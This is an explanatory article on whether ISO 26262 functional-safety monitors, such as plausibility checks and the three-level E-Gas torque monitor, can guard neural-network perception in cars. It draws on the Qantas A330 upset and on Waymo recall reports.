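# Whether ISO 26262 safety monitors can guard learned components whose failures cannot be listed in advance

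## What does a safety monitor in a car do?

A safety monitor is a separate mechanism that observes part of a car's electronics while it runs and can block or override it. If a pedal sensor reports an impossible value, or a controller commands more torque than the driver asked for, the monitor puts the car into a less dangerous state, for instance by limiting engine power. Monitors are usually far simpler than the functions they guard, which makes them easier to test.

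Carmakers build safety monitors under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. The first edition, from 2011, covered passenger cars, and the second, from 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. Both rely heavily on engineers working out in advance what can go wrong, estimating how bad it would be, and designing countermeasures. Cars now also contain neural networks that recognise pedestrians or plan a path, and these can fail on inputs that nobody anticipated. It is unclear whether the older kind of monitor can guard these networks, and the answer depends on what information the monitor needs to work.

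### From hazard to safety goal

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits the standard to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related electrical and electronic systems, such as a stuck sensor, a software bug or a corrupted message. Fire and electric shock are included only if a malfunction directly causes them. The first edition also excluded "nominal performance" (ISO, 2011), meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken. A camera system that works exactly as built but overlooks a cyclist is therefore an awkward case for the standard. ISO has since published separate documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, that address such harm.

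Work under ISO 26262 starts from hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, took the accelerator of an electric car through the process for the US road safety regulator. They identified seven hazards, among them uncontrolled propulsion and sudden loss of power, and set them against 69 driving situations that differ in speed, traffic, visibility, road surface and so on. For each combination, the standard asks for three ratings:

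- severity, from S0 to S3: how badly the crash would hurt people
- exposure, from E0 to E4: how often the car is in that situation
- controllability, from C0 to C3: whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm

The ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, which sets how rigorous the development must be. The standard provides a lookup table, but for classes of 1 and above, adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is rated QM, for ordinary quality management, which is not an ASIL.

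Uncontrolled propulsion at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic is rated ASIL D for a rear-wheel-drive car because drivers spend more than a tenth of their time in such conditions (E4), a crash has a more than 10 percent chance of causing critical or worse injuries (S3), and the driver can hardly control the car (C3). Becker and colleagues rated controllability at C2 for front-wheel drive, which would lower the same case to ASIL C, but the standard assigns each hazard the worst level found in any situation. The ratings are less exact than they look, since the analysts disagreed about the level for two of the seven hazards and had little objective data to settle the matter.

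Each hazard then becomes a safety goal. The goal for uncontrolled propulsion, which must be met with the rigour of ASIL D, is to prevent the car from accelerating above a given limit for longer than a given time. This goal limits the car's motion without naming any cause. The next step identifies causes. One method gave 30 failure modes with 90 potential causes, and a second, which works backwards from unsafe commands, gave 1,048 causal factors. From these results, the study derived 202 safety requirements, many for checks that run while the car drives.

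### Faults, errors and failures

AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024), a guide from the industry partnership that standardises car software, describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is a defect in the system, and it may have no effect for years. A damaged memory cell, for example, is harmless until the program reads it. When the system uses the defective part, the fault can cause an error, which is a state different from the one the system would otherwise be in. The error becomes a failure if it gets past the system's boundary, so that the system no longer does what its specification requires. The chain then repeats one level up, since a sensor's failure is a fault in the controller that relies on it.

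Software monitors detect errors, not the faults that cause them. A pedal position of 140 percent is an error whether it comes from a broken wire, a failing chip or a programming mistake. This is a strength of monitoring, because the check doesn't need to identify the cause as long as the effect looks wrong.

Faults come in two kinds, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) puts failures from both within the standard's scope. Random hardware faults occur unpredictably, as when a part wears out or a stray particle flips a bit, but engineers can assign them a failure rate. Systematic faults, such as a bug, a missing requirement or a wrong constant, are built into the design. Every car of that model has them, and they show up whenever the triggering conditions recur.

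Runtime checks mostly target random faults, while the main defence against systematic faults is careful development. AUTOSAR likewise leaves design faults to debugging and the development process. It adds that the same checks can catch a design fault if its effects look like those of a random fault, a condition that will matter for neural networks.

### The checks themselves

The software part of the 2011 edition listed six mechanisms for detecting errors. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reproduce the list as part of a review of every software requirement in the standard:

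- Range checks of input and output data. The program compares a value with fixed limits, such as 0 and 100 percent of pedal travel.
- Plausibility checks. The program tests whether a signal is physically possible or agrees with other signals. Speed cannot jump by 50 km/h in a tenth of a second, and engine speed has to fit the road speed and the gear.
- Detection of data errors. Checksums and parity bits reveal that a value has changed in memory or on its way between two units.
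- An external monitoring facility. A second device watches the main processor from outside. In one version, the "quizzer", the second device sends a set of inputs at fixed intervals and starts a countermeasure if the expected answer does not come back in time.
- Control-flow monitoring. This confirms that the program executes its steps in the right order, with none skipped or repeated.
- Diverse software design. Two differently built programs do the same job, so that a comparison exposes a bug present in only one of them.

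Production systems combine these, as in the three-level monitor common in throttle control. The 2018 edition still lists checks much like the first two in its part on hardware. Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References*, from the chip maker's safety manual, cites three such checks for sensors and gives their ratings for the share of failures detected, which are low for a valid-range check, medium for a "rationality" check and high for correlation between sensors.

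A plausibility check is often just an if-statement in the code. It uses little memory and its running time is predictable. According to AUTOSAR, such checks are limited by the designer's ability to define valid values from the requirements or from knowledge of the application.

### Two sensors on one pedal

The accelerator pedal shows how the pieces fit together. In a car with electronic throttle control, sensors measure the pedal's position and a controller turns the reading into a torque command. Suppose there are two sensors, with made-up but realistic numbers. Sensor 1 gives 0.5 volts with the pedal released and 4.5 volts with the pedal fully down. Sensor 2 gives 0.25 and 2.25 volts. The controller converts each voltage into a share of pedal travel:

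p₁ = (V₁ − 0.5) / 4  and  p₂ = (V₂ − 0.25) / 2

The controller accepts the pair if p₁ and p₂ differ by no more than 0.10, or 10 percentage points. It has to allow some difference because two sensors never agree exactly. If a larger difference lasts for more than 100 milliseconds, the controller treats it as a fault. The wait keeps a burst of electrical noise from stranding the driver.

Now the driver holds the pedal at 20 percent, so the sensors output 1.3 and 0.65 volts. A connection in sensor 1 corrodes and its voltage jumps to 3.7, which corresponds to 80 percent. A range check misses the fault because 3.7 volts is within the allowed range. The comparison trips because the two readings differ by 60 percentage points.

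The slopes differ because the designers anticipated that the two signal wires might touch. If they do, both carry the same voltage V, and the formulas give readings that differ by V/4. Sensor 1's valid output is never below 0.5 volts, so the gap is at least 12.5 points and the check catches this fault too. With two identical sensors, the readings would match and the check would miss the short circuit.

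After the monitor detects a fault, the car needs to enter a safe state, an operating mode without unreasonable risk, which depends on what still works. In the scheme of Becker and colleagues, a car with one failed pedal sensor still responds to the pedal but builds up torque more slowly, and an amber light comes on. If both sensors have failed, the car produces torque without pedal input, its speed is limited to slightly above creeping, and a red light comes on. The corroded connection doesn't fit clearly into either case. Each sensor's value is valid by itself, so comparing them shows that they disagree but not which one is wrong. A cautious designer would treat this as a failure of both sensors unless another signal can show which one is right.

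Detection and the switch to the safe state must both fit within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from the occurrence of a fault to the earliest moment it could cause a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acted. Becker and colleagues leave most of the values open because they depend on the vehicle, but they report that some companies allow 200 milliseconds to reach a safe state when the controller can no longer control the torque command. With that limit, the 100 milliseconds of waiting leave another 100 for the reaction. A car at 100 km/h travels about 5.6 metres in 200 milliseconds.

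The same check can miss an equally dangerous fault. Suppose the bracket that holds both sensors comes loose, and both report 60 percent while the pedal is at 20 percent. Their voltages, 2.9 and 1.45, are in range and indicate the same pedal position, so the monitor detects no fault while the car accelerates.

ISO gives a similar example in its vocabulary, under "common mode failure". A system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors fail but their readings still differ by less than 5 °C, the system does not detect the fault. The usual remedy is to look for shared causes beforehand, which helps only with the causes someone has thought of. Becker and colleagues, for instance, require that a fault in the power supply or communication path of one redundant element not affect the other.

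The design also has another safeguard. If the driver brakes while the pedal signal still demands power and the car is above a set speed, the controller cuts torque to a preset level, regardless of the pedal signal. This would help with the loose bracket, although no one designed it for that fault. It depends on the driver noticing the problem and braking.

### A component with no full specification

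A learned component is a part of the system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than a written specification. The standard example is a camera-based pedestrian detector, which takes an image and returns boxes around the people in it, often with a confidence score for each box. The network is made of layers of simple connected units. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, note that such a network may have hundreds of millions of adjustable weights, and that training sets these from examples, without a programmer writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. An engineer can read the weights but can't review them the way they would review source code.

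Salay and Czarnecki argue that training examples cannot serve as the specification, because a specification covers a whole set of inputs, possibly an infinite one, while a training set contains only some of them and may not be representative of the rest. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) holds that data do specify what a learned component should do, but that the specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. It also concludes that perception systems built this way will never be perfect and that system designers have to plan for that.

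All six mechanisms can fail to catch a pedestrian detector that simply misses someone. For example, a person carrying a large sheet of cardboard steps into the road, and the detector gives the region a pedestrian score of 0.03. The score is within the valid range of 0 to 1, the checksums match, the program ran its steps in order, and the result arrived on time. Test images from an external monitor would still get their expected answers, because the hardware is fine. The next frame gives 0.04, so the output is also consistent over time. A second, differently built network might detect the person, or might miss them for the same reason as the first.

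The miss is closer to a systematic fault than to a broken part such as a corroded connection, because every car with the same network would respond to the same image in the same way. Unlike an ordinary bug, it can't be traced to a faulty line of code, and no written requirement specifies what the network should have done with that particular image.

Salay and Czarnecki assessed the six mechanisms for learned components. They judged that range checks and control-flow monitoring carry over unchanged and that diverse design remains usable, with diversity in the models or the training data. Plausibility checks, data-error detection and external monitoring depend on a partial specification and work only within its scope. One of their examples of a partial specification is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. A monitor using this rule could reject a "pedestrian" the height of a lamp post,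 but could not use it to find a pedestrian the detector never reported.

So the detector's output can be in range, on time and self-consistent, and still be wrong. The loose bracket caused the same problem for the pedal check, but a third sensor mounted elsewhere would have exposed that error, because pedal position is a simple quantity. Checking the pedestrian detector in the same way would require knowing whether a person is in the road, which is what the detector was there to find out. A monitor that could determine that reliably would make the detector unnecessary, so any useful monitor has to check something easier.

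## What must a conventional monitor know in advance?

Ordinary car monitors depend only partly on a list of known faults. ISO 26262 judges hardware monitors by figures that depend on a list of failures, but the usual monitor for engine torque needs no list of what might go wrong in the function it guards. An obvious objection to guarding a neural network with ordinary monitors is that nobody can list the network's faults. Conventional lists also have gaps, though, as an airliner accident in 2008 showed.

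### What the 99 percent refers to

Engineers usually build the list with a failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. For each part, they write down every way it can fail and trace each failure's effect on the unit and then on the vehicle. A pedal sensor, for example, might lose its connection, stick at one value or drift slowly. The engineers assign each failure mode a share of the part's failure rate and note which check, if any, would detect it.

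*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on the airliner accident, describes one such analysis in detail. The analysis covered a unit that supplies an Airbus A330 with airspeed, altitude and similar data. The manufacturer divided each circuit module into the smallest groups of components that perform a function. It took failure rates for components such as capacitors, transistors and memory chips from a US military handbook, and used its own service experience to divide each rate among failure modes. It then worked out what each failure would do and whether the unit's self-tests would detect it. For the processor module, it calculated 6.34 detected and 0.10 undetected failures per million flight hours, so the self-tests would catch about 98.5 percent of failures.

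In ISO 26262, this share is called diagnostic coverage. The low, medium and high ratings that the standard gives to sensor checks stand for 60, 90 and 99 percent. For a whole system, engineers combine the results in the single-point fault metric:

SPFM = 1 − λ_undetected / λ_total

Here λ_total is the failure rate of all the safety-related hardware. λ_undetected is the rate of failures that could lead directly to a violation of a safety goal and that no safety mechanism detects or controls. The standard's targets are 90 percent for ASIL B, 97 percent for ASIL C and 99 percent for ASIL D. Engineers state the rates in FIT (failures per billion hours of operation).

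Suppose a sensor has a failure rate of 100 FIT and any of its failures could be dangerous. The analysts spread the 100 FIT over the modes on their list and show that the monitor detects 99 percent of them. They report a metric of 99 percent, which just meets the target for ASIL D. In reality, 5 of the 100 FIT come from failure modes that nobody listed, and the monitor misses them all. The listed modes then account for 95 FIT, of which 1 percent goes undetected:

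λ_undetected = 0.01 × 95 + 5 = 5.95 FIT

SPFM = 1 − 5.95 / 100 ≈ 94 percent

The sensor now misses the target for ASIL C as well, and undetected failures are about six times as frequent as the analysts believe. In a fleet of a million cars that each run 400 hours a year, the analysts would expect one such failure every two and a half years, but more than two would occur each year. Improving the checks for the listed modes would barely help, since even perfect detection of those modes would leave the metric at 95 percent.

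The 94 percent is a worst case, because a monitor can catch an unlisted failure if its effects resemble those of a listed one. If the monitor caught all 5 FIT, the metric would be slightly above 99 percent. The analysis cannot show where the true value lies between these two figures, because an unlisted mode has no row in the table. The metric also leaves out software bugs and other systematic faults, which have no failure rate to enter.

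So 99 percent coverage means 99 percent of the failures that the analysts thought of, weighted by how often they expect each one.

### The E-Gas concept

Engineers can also try to list everything that might make a car accelerate against the driver's wishes. NASA did this for the US road safety regulator after complaints about Toyota cars. Its report, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, arranges the postulated faults in branching "fishbone" diagrams, one for each major area of the throttle system, with a table showing how the engineers dealt with each entry. They settled most entries, though not all, by analysis or testing.

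Carmakers had meanwhile agreed on a monitor for the same hazard that doesn't depend on such a list. According to *Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013), the first functional safety concepts appeared about fifteen years earlier, and manufacturers later harmonised their solutions, which led to ISO 26262 and to recommendations known as E-Gas. The name refers to the electronic accelerator pedal. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an automotive engineer's guide to the scheme, traces it to a working group of German carmakers and describes three levels:

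- Level 1 is the engine control function itself. It also includes diagnosis of the sensors and actuators, such as range checks and tests for short circuits.
- Level 2 monitors the function. It checks whether what level 1 is doing is permissible, and triggers a reaction if it isn't.
- Level 3 monitors the processor. A separate device quizzes it and can trigger a reaction without the processor's help.

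In engine control, level 2 computes a permissible torque. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver holds the pedal at 20 percent while the engine turns at 2,000 revolutions per minute. Level 1 uses a large program that also handles cruise control, gear changes, idling and emissions, and calculates a torque of 60 newton metres. Level 2 applies a much simpler calculation to the pedal position and engine speed, and gets an upper limit of 80 newton metres. It also estimates how much torque the engine is producing, for example from the air and fuel going in. If the estimate stays above this limit for longer than a set time, level 2 limits the engine's power.

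Suppose the real torque rises to 150 newton metres. The cause could be a bug in the cruise control code, a flipped bit in memory, a wrong constant or a throttle plate that sticks open. Level 2 makes the same comparison in every case, and its designers need not have thought of any of these causes. They could replace all of level 1 with a different program and keep the monitor, as long as the torque limit still made sense.

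The designers do have to settle three other things beforehand. They need a definition of the dangerous output, which here is more torque than the driver's request justifies. They need a reference to compare the output with that is simple enough to verify and independent enough not to repeat level 1's mistakes. They also need a safe state. The E-Gas guidelines call for graded reactions and permit stopping the engine only when no other controllable reaction is certain to work.

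The definition also determines which errors the monitor cannot detect. In the example, it would not detect an error that raised the torque from 60 to 75 newton metres, because the limit has to leave room for legitimate differences between the two calculations. That is acceptable only if drivers can easily handle an excess of this size. The monitor would also not detect a loss of power, since it checks only for too much torque. Becker and colleagues counted sudden loss of power among the hazards of an electric car, so a complete design needs some other protection against it.

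The other two levels still need fault lists. The sensor tests in level 1 look for known electrical faults, and level 3 exists because a broken processor could corrupt levels 1 and 2 together. The guidelines also require a test of the shutoff paths in every driving cycle, because a broken path would otherwise stay hidden until the car needed it. Engineers therefore still have to analyse how the monitor, its processor and its sensors can fail, but for excess torque they do not have to analyse how the main function might go wrong. This makes the scheme interesting for learned components, because the monitor can stay an ordinary program that engineers can analyse even if they cannot analyse the function.

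The reference can be wrong if its inputs are wrong. Level 2 computes the permissible torque from the pedal signal, so the loose bracket that distorts both pedal sensors' readings raises the limit along with the command, and the monitor detects no problem. The guidelines partly address this by making the sender of a torque request responsible for its content, while the engine controller checks that the message is current and arrived intact.

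E-Gas was developed for combustion engines but has also been applied to electric motors. *Functional Safety and Secure CAN in Motor Control System Design* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2017) bases the control of an electric car's motor on the same three levels. An electric motor burns no fuel from which to estimate torque, so the paper presents an estimation algorithm for permanent-magnet synchronous motors, a common type in electric cars. Its design also authenticates the messages between the vehicle's main controller and the motor controller, because an attacker could otherwise shift the reference by forging a torque request.

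Switching to an electric motor also changes which outputs are dangerous. An electric motor can brake the car strongly or drive it backwards, so "too much torque" no longer covers every dangerous output, and someone has to notice this and extend the definition. Lists of dangerous outputs can therefore have gaps too, although it's much easier to work out what a motor can do to a car than to work out everything that could make it do so.

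Opinions differ somewhat on which ASILs the layout suits. *EGAS Architecture Concept* calls it a good design for ASIL B and below, but prefers two processing units with diagnostics for ASIL C and D. This reservation concerns the hardware that runs the monitor, not the comparison of torques.

### The accident near Learmonth

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems. Two minutes later, the flight control computers abruptly pitched the aircraft nose-down. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and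 nine of the 12 crew, and twelve people were seriously hurt.

The important spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls, so the A330's computers push the nose down when they read a high value. A false reading could trigger the same response, so the designers had built a filter to prevent this.

The filter compared the three units' readings 25 times a second. If one reading differed too much from the middle one for more than a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. They normally calculated flight commands from the average of readings 1 and 2. If either reading jumped away from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the current readings. For the first sample after the hold, they accepted the new average without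 comparing the three readings or limiting how fast the value could change.

Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation, and ATSB gives the sequence:

1. A first spike in reading 1 starts the 1.2-second hold. The computers go on using the last good value of 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ends within a second, so the computers do not reject the unit.
3. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, is present when the hold ends. The computers average it with the correct 2.3 degrees from unit 2 and get about 26 degrees.
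4. Two protective functions respond to this apparent stall. One adds 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other adds 6.

The filter handled almost every pattern of false values from a single unit, including a sudden lasting jump, a drifting value, a single spike, and further spikes during the hold. Even on the accident flight, it blocked almost all of the many spikes. With one faulty unit, it failed only when a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the start of the first.

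Airbus added the 1.2-second hold when it redesigned the filter after a test flight in December 1991. On that flight, sensors 2 and 3, which sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, were both briefly wrong, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left. Airbus checked the new filter with simulations, tests and a safety assessment. None of these exposed the new weakness, although the final safety assessment of the flight control system ran to more than 2,000 pages.

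That assessment did list the dangerous output: an angle-of-attack value higher than the real one, and a resulting pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. It listed only one cause, two air data units giving wrong values at the same time, and put the probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had also considered failures of a single unit, including spikes, and concluded that the filter could handle any of them.

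The FMEA for the air data unit covered hardware failures one at a time, and none of those it listed led to frequent spikes. At Airbus's request, the manufacturer had also estimated the rates of ten general kinds of wrong output. One of these, "indeterminate output", could be any value, so it included the spikes. But it was too vague to suggest a test, and nobody worked out what a series of spikes would do to the filter.

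The unit's self-tests missed the fault for similar reasons. Its processor apparently attached the value of one quantity to the label of another, so an altitude, say, could go out as an angle of attack. The range checks came earlier in the processing, and most of the spikes would have passed them anyway. Another test sent out a dummy value and read it back, but did not check the real flight data. The investigators never found out what triggered the fault.

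Better coverage figures would not have given much warning either. The fault had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, or about 23 FIT. The manufacturer had calculated roughly 6,400 FIT for the whole processor module, so adding this fault to the table would have lowered the module's detection rate by only about a third of a percentage point. That rate measures how often failures are detected, so a failure that injures 119 people counts the same as one with no consequences.

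The system still met its certification target. This was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. That is within the range regulators accepted for a hazardous event that is unlikely to destroy the aircraft. Conventional engineering can tolerate an incomplete list of failures as long as the missing ones rarely happen, as was the case here. But the evidence that they were rare came from decades of flying, and the analysis done beforehand could not have supplied it.

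### Listing causes and listing outputs

The A330's computers could have recognised the spike as false when the hold ended, because units 2 and 3 were working normally throughout the flight and supplied two correct readings. The computers did not use those readings for that one sample. A second channel in each flight control computer recalculated the elevator position as a check, but it applied the same filter logic to the same data and made the same mistake. It raised an alarm only because the two channels sampled the data at slightly different times, and the alarm came about two seconds after the dive began, too late to prevent the injuries. Recalculation protects against an error only if the method or the inputs differ enough that the error does not recur, which is why E-Gas uses a separate, simpler calculation at level 2.

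The ATSB names several features that would have prevented the problem or reduced its effect, including limits on how fast each reading may change, range checks on the inputs, and a comparison between the angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch. The pitch comparison relies only on the known relation between the two quantities in steady flight, so designers don't need to know why an angle of attack reading might be wrong. The ATSB adds that each extra check takes computing time and can introduce errors, so designers include one only when they see a need.

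The investigators doubt that a broader requirement would have been enough. Airbus could have required the filter to withstand any failure of a single unit, but its engineers already believed that it did, so they might not have run any further tests. The investigators think Airbus would probably have found the flaw by systematically examining how the filter responds to every kind of input in each of its modes, and especially when it switches between modes. Such an examination covers any input the filter could receive, even if no one can explain how a sensor would produce it. It's practical for a small piece of logic like this one, though not for a whole flight control system.

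Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check for readings that oscillate or are otherwise inconsistent over time. If a unit fails the check, the computers ignore its air data for the rest of the flight. The new check still tests for a pattern, but a much broader one than two spikes a fixed time apart.

Lists of dangerous outputs are usually far shorter than lists of causes. In a companion study of diesel cars, Becker and colleagues identified five safety goals for the accelerator system and derived 204 safety requirements from them. A short list is easier to review, and adding a new sensor or program to the car need not make it longer. It doesn't entirely replace the list of causes, because engineers who want to claim 99 percent coverage still need failure modes and rates to calculate that figure. A torque monitor can stop unforeseen failures, but engineers can't know beforehand what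 share of them it will stop.

A conventional monitor therefore does not need a list of causes if its designers can define the dangerous output and have an independent reference for recognising it. For engine torque, the reference is a limit calculated from the pedal position and engine speed. Without such a reference, the designers have to describe wrong values in advance, and the monitor can detect only the ones they describe.

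## Why can the failures of a learned component not be listed in advance?

Engineers can quickly list the few ways a pedestrian detector can be wrong, but they can't list the images that make it wrong or say what inside the network causes the errors. A conventional failure analysis pairs each way of failing with a cause and a rate, and for a learned component both are largely missing.

### Wrong outputs

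An object detector gives each box it draws a class label, such as "pedestrian" or "car". Comparing the boxes and labels with the objects that are really there reveals only a few kinds of error:

- Missed object: a person in the road has no box.
- Invented object: a box surrounds empty road.
- Wrong position: the box is near the person but too far off, or has the wrong size.
- Wrong class: the label on a cyclist reads "car".
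- Flicker: a box disappears and returns from one frame to the next, or its label keeps changing.

For a single image, the first four cover nearly everything, because every real object either has a matching box or doesn't, and every box either matches an object or doesn't. Whether a box counts as a match depends on a threshold, which engineers usually apply to intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover.

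Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 50 pixels wide and 150 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes overlap by 40 × 150 = 6,000 pixels and together cover 9,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. Most applications use a threshold of 0.5 and would count this as a correct detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, and sets the threshold at 0.7 because landing requires a more exact position. At that threshold, the pedestrian example would count as two errors, a false detection and a missed object.

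A monitor can use such a list to check for boxes of implausible size or labels that flip between frames. But if the detector misses an object in every frame, as with the person carrying cardboard, the monitor has nothing to check. "Missed object" is as vague as "indeterminate output" was in the A330 analysis, because it covers every pedestrian the detector will ever miss and doesn't help engineers design a test that would provoke a miss.

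The list also covers only detection errors. Other software determines how the vehicle responds to an object, and that response can be wrong even when every bounding box is correct. Errors of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason or entering a closed lane, are just as easy to name, but naming them doesn't make it possible to predict when they will happen.

### Inputs that cause them

A pedal sensor read with 12 bits of precision has 4,096 possible values. Two sensors have about 16.8 million possible pairs, and a computer can run the pedal check on every one. A tiny grey image of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades has about 10^24,082 possible versions, too many to test. Most look like static, but no rule picks out the ones that look like a street. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can validate a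 perception network over all the conditions it is meant for.

The number of possible inputs only partly explains why a learned component's failures cannot be listed in advance, since ordinary programs can have enormous numbers of inputs too. Testers of ordinary programs can group inputs that the specification treats alike. For example, an engine controller should reject every pedal reading above 100 percent, so testers can check a few readings around the limit instead of all of them. A pedestrian detector has no specification that divides its inputs this way. Engineers can group images by weather, clothing and distance, but the network may not respond the same way to every image in a group. For example, it might detect two people in red coats in the rain and miss a third.

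According to the National Academies, the safety of a learned component depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between several training examples should get a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting this condition, and testing can confirm it only for the images in the test set.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the software methods in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 remain usable without a specification, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. Only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable, even if engineers can read the program.

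### Causes inside the network

The failure analysis of the A330's air data unit relied on groups of components with known functions. A neural network also has parts, but no single part has its own requirement. Nobody can pick out the weights that recognise people carrying cardboard and ask what happens if they are wrong. Dario and colleagues consider rules about neuron values uninformative for system safety, because an unusual value in a neuron does not translate into a hazard on the road.

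Salay and Czarnecki also considered the reverse case, in which the specification is complete but nobody can interpret the program. Almost all the testing methods would still work, but only about a quarter of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs, would. They point out that people are experts at recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer could spot bad logic in a detector even without a specification if the logic were readable.

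Engineers can list general causes of failure, and ISO/PAS 8800 arranges such causes in a causal model. The National Academies name gaps in the training data, a tendency to favour common cases, mistakes by the people who label images, and spurious correlations. In their example of a spurious correlation, a network for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background. An engineer with "spurious correlation" on a checklist would still have had to think of snow to predict that the network might mistake a dog in the snow for a bear.

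Dario and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to link the conventional categories of fault to particular inputs. Faults in the system's interaction with its surroundings were the easiest to link, because many of them involve conditions the system was never meant for. It is far harder to find the inputs that would trigger development mistakes or physical defects.

### Three classes of dangerous input

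Instead of sorting inputs by cause, Dario and colleagues sort them by two boundaries. One is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system should work. The other is the range of the training data. This gives three classes of dangerous input:

1. inputs outside the ODD
2. inputs inside the ODD but unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs
3. inputs like the training data that the model still gets wrong

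The first class is the easiest to describe because it contains everything outside the ODD. The runway detector's ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within a cone-shaped approach area. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. A few comparisons using the aircraft's position and attitude determine whether it is in the cone.

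Even so, only 64 percent of the 12,212 training images were inside the cone, and the researchers had to remove the others. The dataset had no weather information, so their monitor could check only the cone. The National Academies note a related problem with cars, which may need a learned component to recognise fog. If that component makes an error, the car can be outside its ODD without detecting it.

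The second class is open-ended, but Ferreira and colleagues name several ways an input may differ from the training data. Fog or a defective camera changes how the whole image looks. A familiar kind of object may have unfamiliar features, such as a pedestrian's winter clothes when the detector was trained in summer, or may be in an odd position, such as an overturned truck. An object may also belong to none of the network's classes. For example, a network trained on a well-known set of street scenes can't label a dog correctly because it has no "dog" class. New kinds of object keep appearing on the road, so engineers can't list them all in advance.

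In the third class, the detector misses a person in an image of an ordinary street on an ordinary day, even though the image resembles thousands of training images. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, even the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, got about 9 in 100 test images wrong, although they treat the test and training images as coming from the same distribution. Dario and colleagues say that it is rarely possible to understand why such errors occur. One known source is adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image in ways people can't see to mislead the network.

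This class is the hardest to list because its members have nothing in common except the error. An engineer needs both the right answer and the network's answer to know that an image belongs to it, and has neither for an image that no camera has taken yet. Describing the surroundings more carefully doesn't help, because the surroundings are normal.

Two networks trained on the same data can also fail on different images, so part of any list of failures may no longer apply after engineers retrain the network. Researchers call any input that a given model gets wrong an out-of-model-scope (OMS) input. The term covers the whole third class and the OOD inputs that the model gets wrong, but not the many OOD inputs that it handles correctly. Each of the three classes needs its own kind of detector.

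### Failures found in robotaxis

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, announced at least six safety recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. The company files a report on each recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The reports show what kinds of failure appear only in service, although they contain little about the causes.

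NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles whose software led to collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions from December 2022 to April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more from 2024, none of which hurt anyone. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barriers or how it responded to them, without specifying which. Waymo's engineers had identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA began investigating in May 2024, but the report doesn't show whether they had done so before the first collision.

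The second case involves school buses, which other drivers in the US must not pass while the red lights flash and the stop arm is out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus drove on too early. The software had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed the car as blocking a vehicle and moved it to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and recalled 3,067 vehicles.

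The old feature and the new prediction method caused the problem only in combination, so a review of either one alone could easily have missed it. Waymo had installed a correction in all affected cars by 17 November 2025. The following January, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, committing the same violation as before but for a different reason (National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

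In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's correction was adequate, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo declared it complete. NHTSA has not yet determined the causes, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

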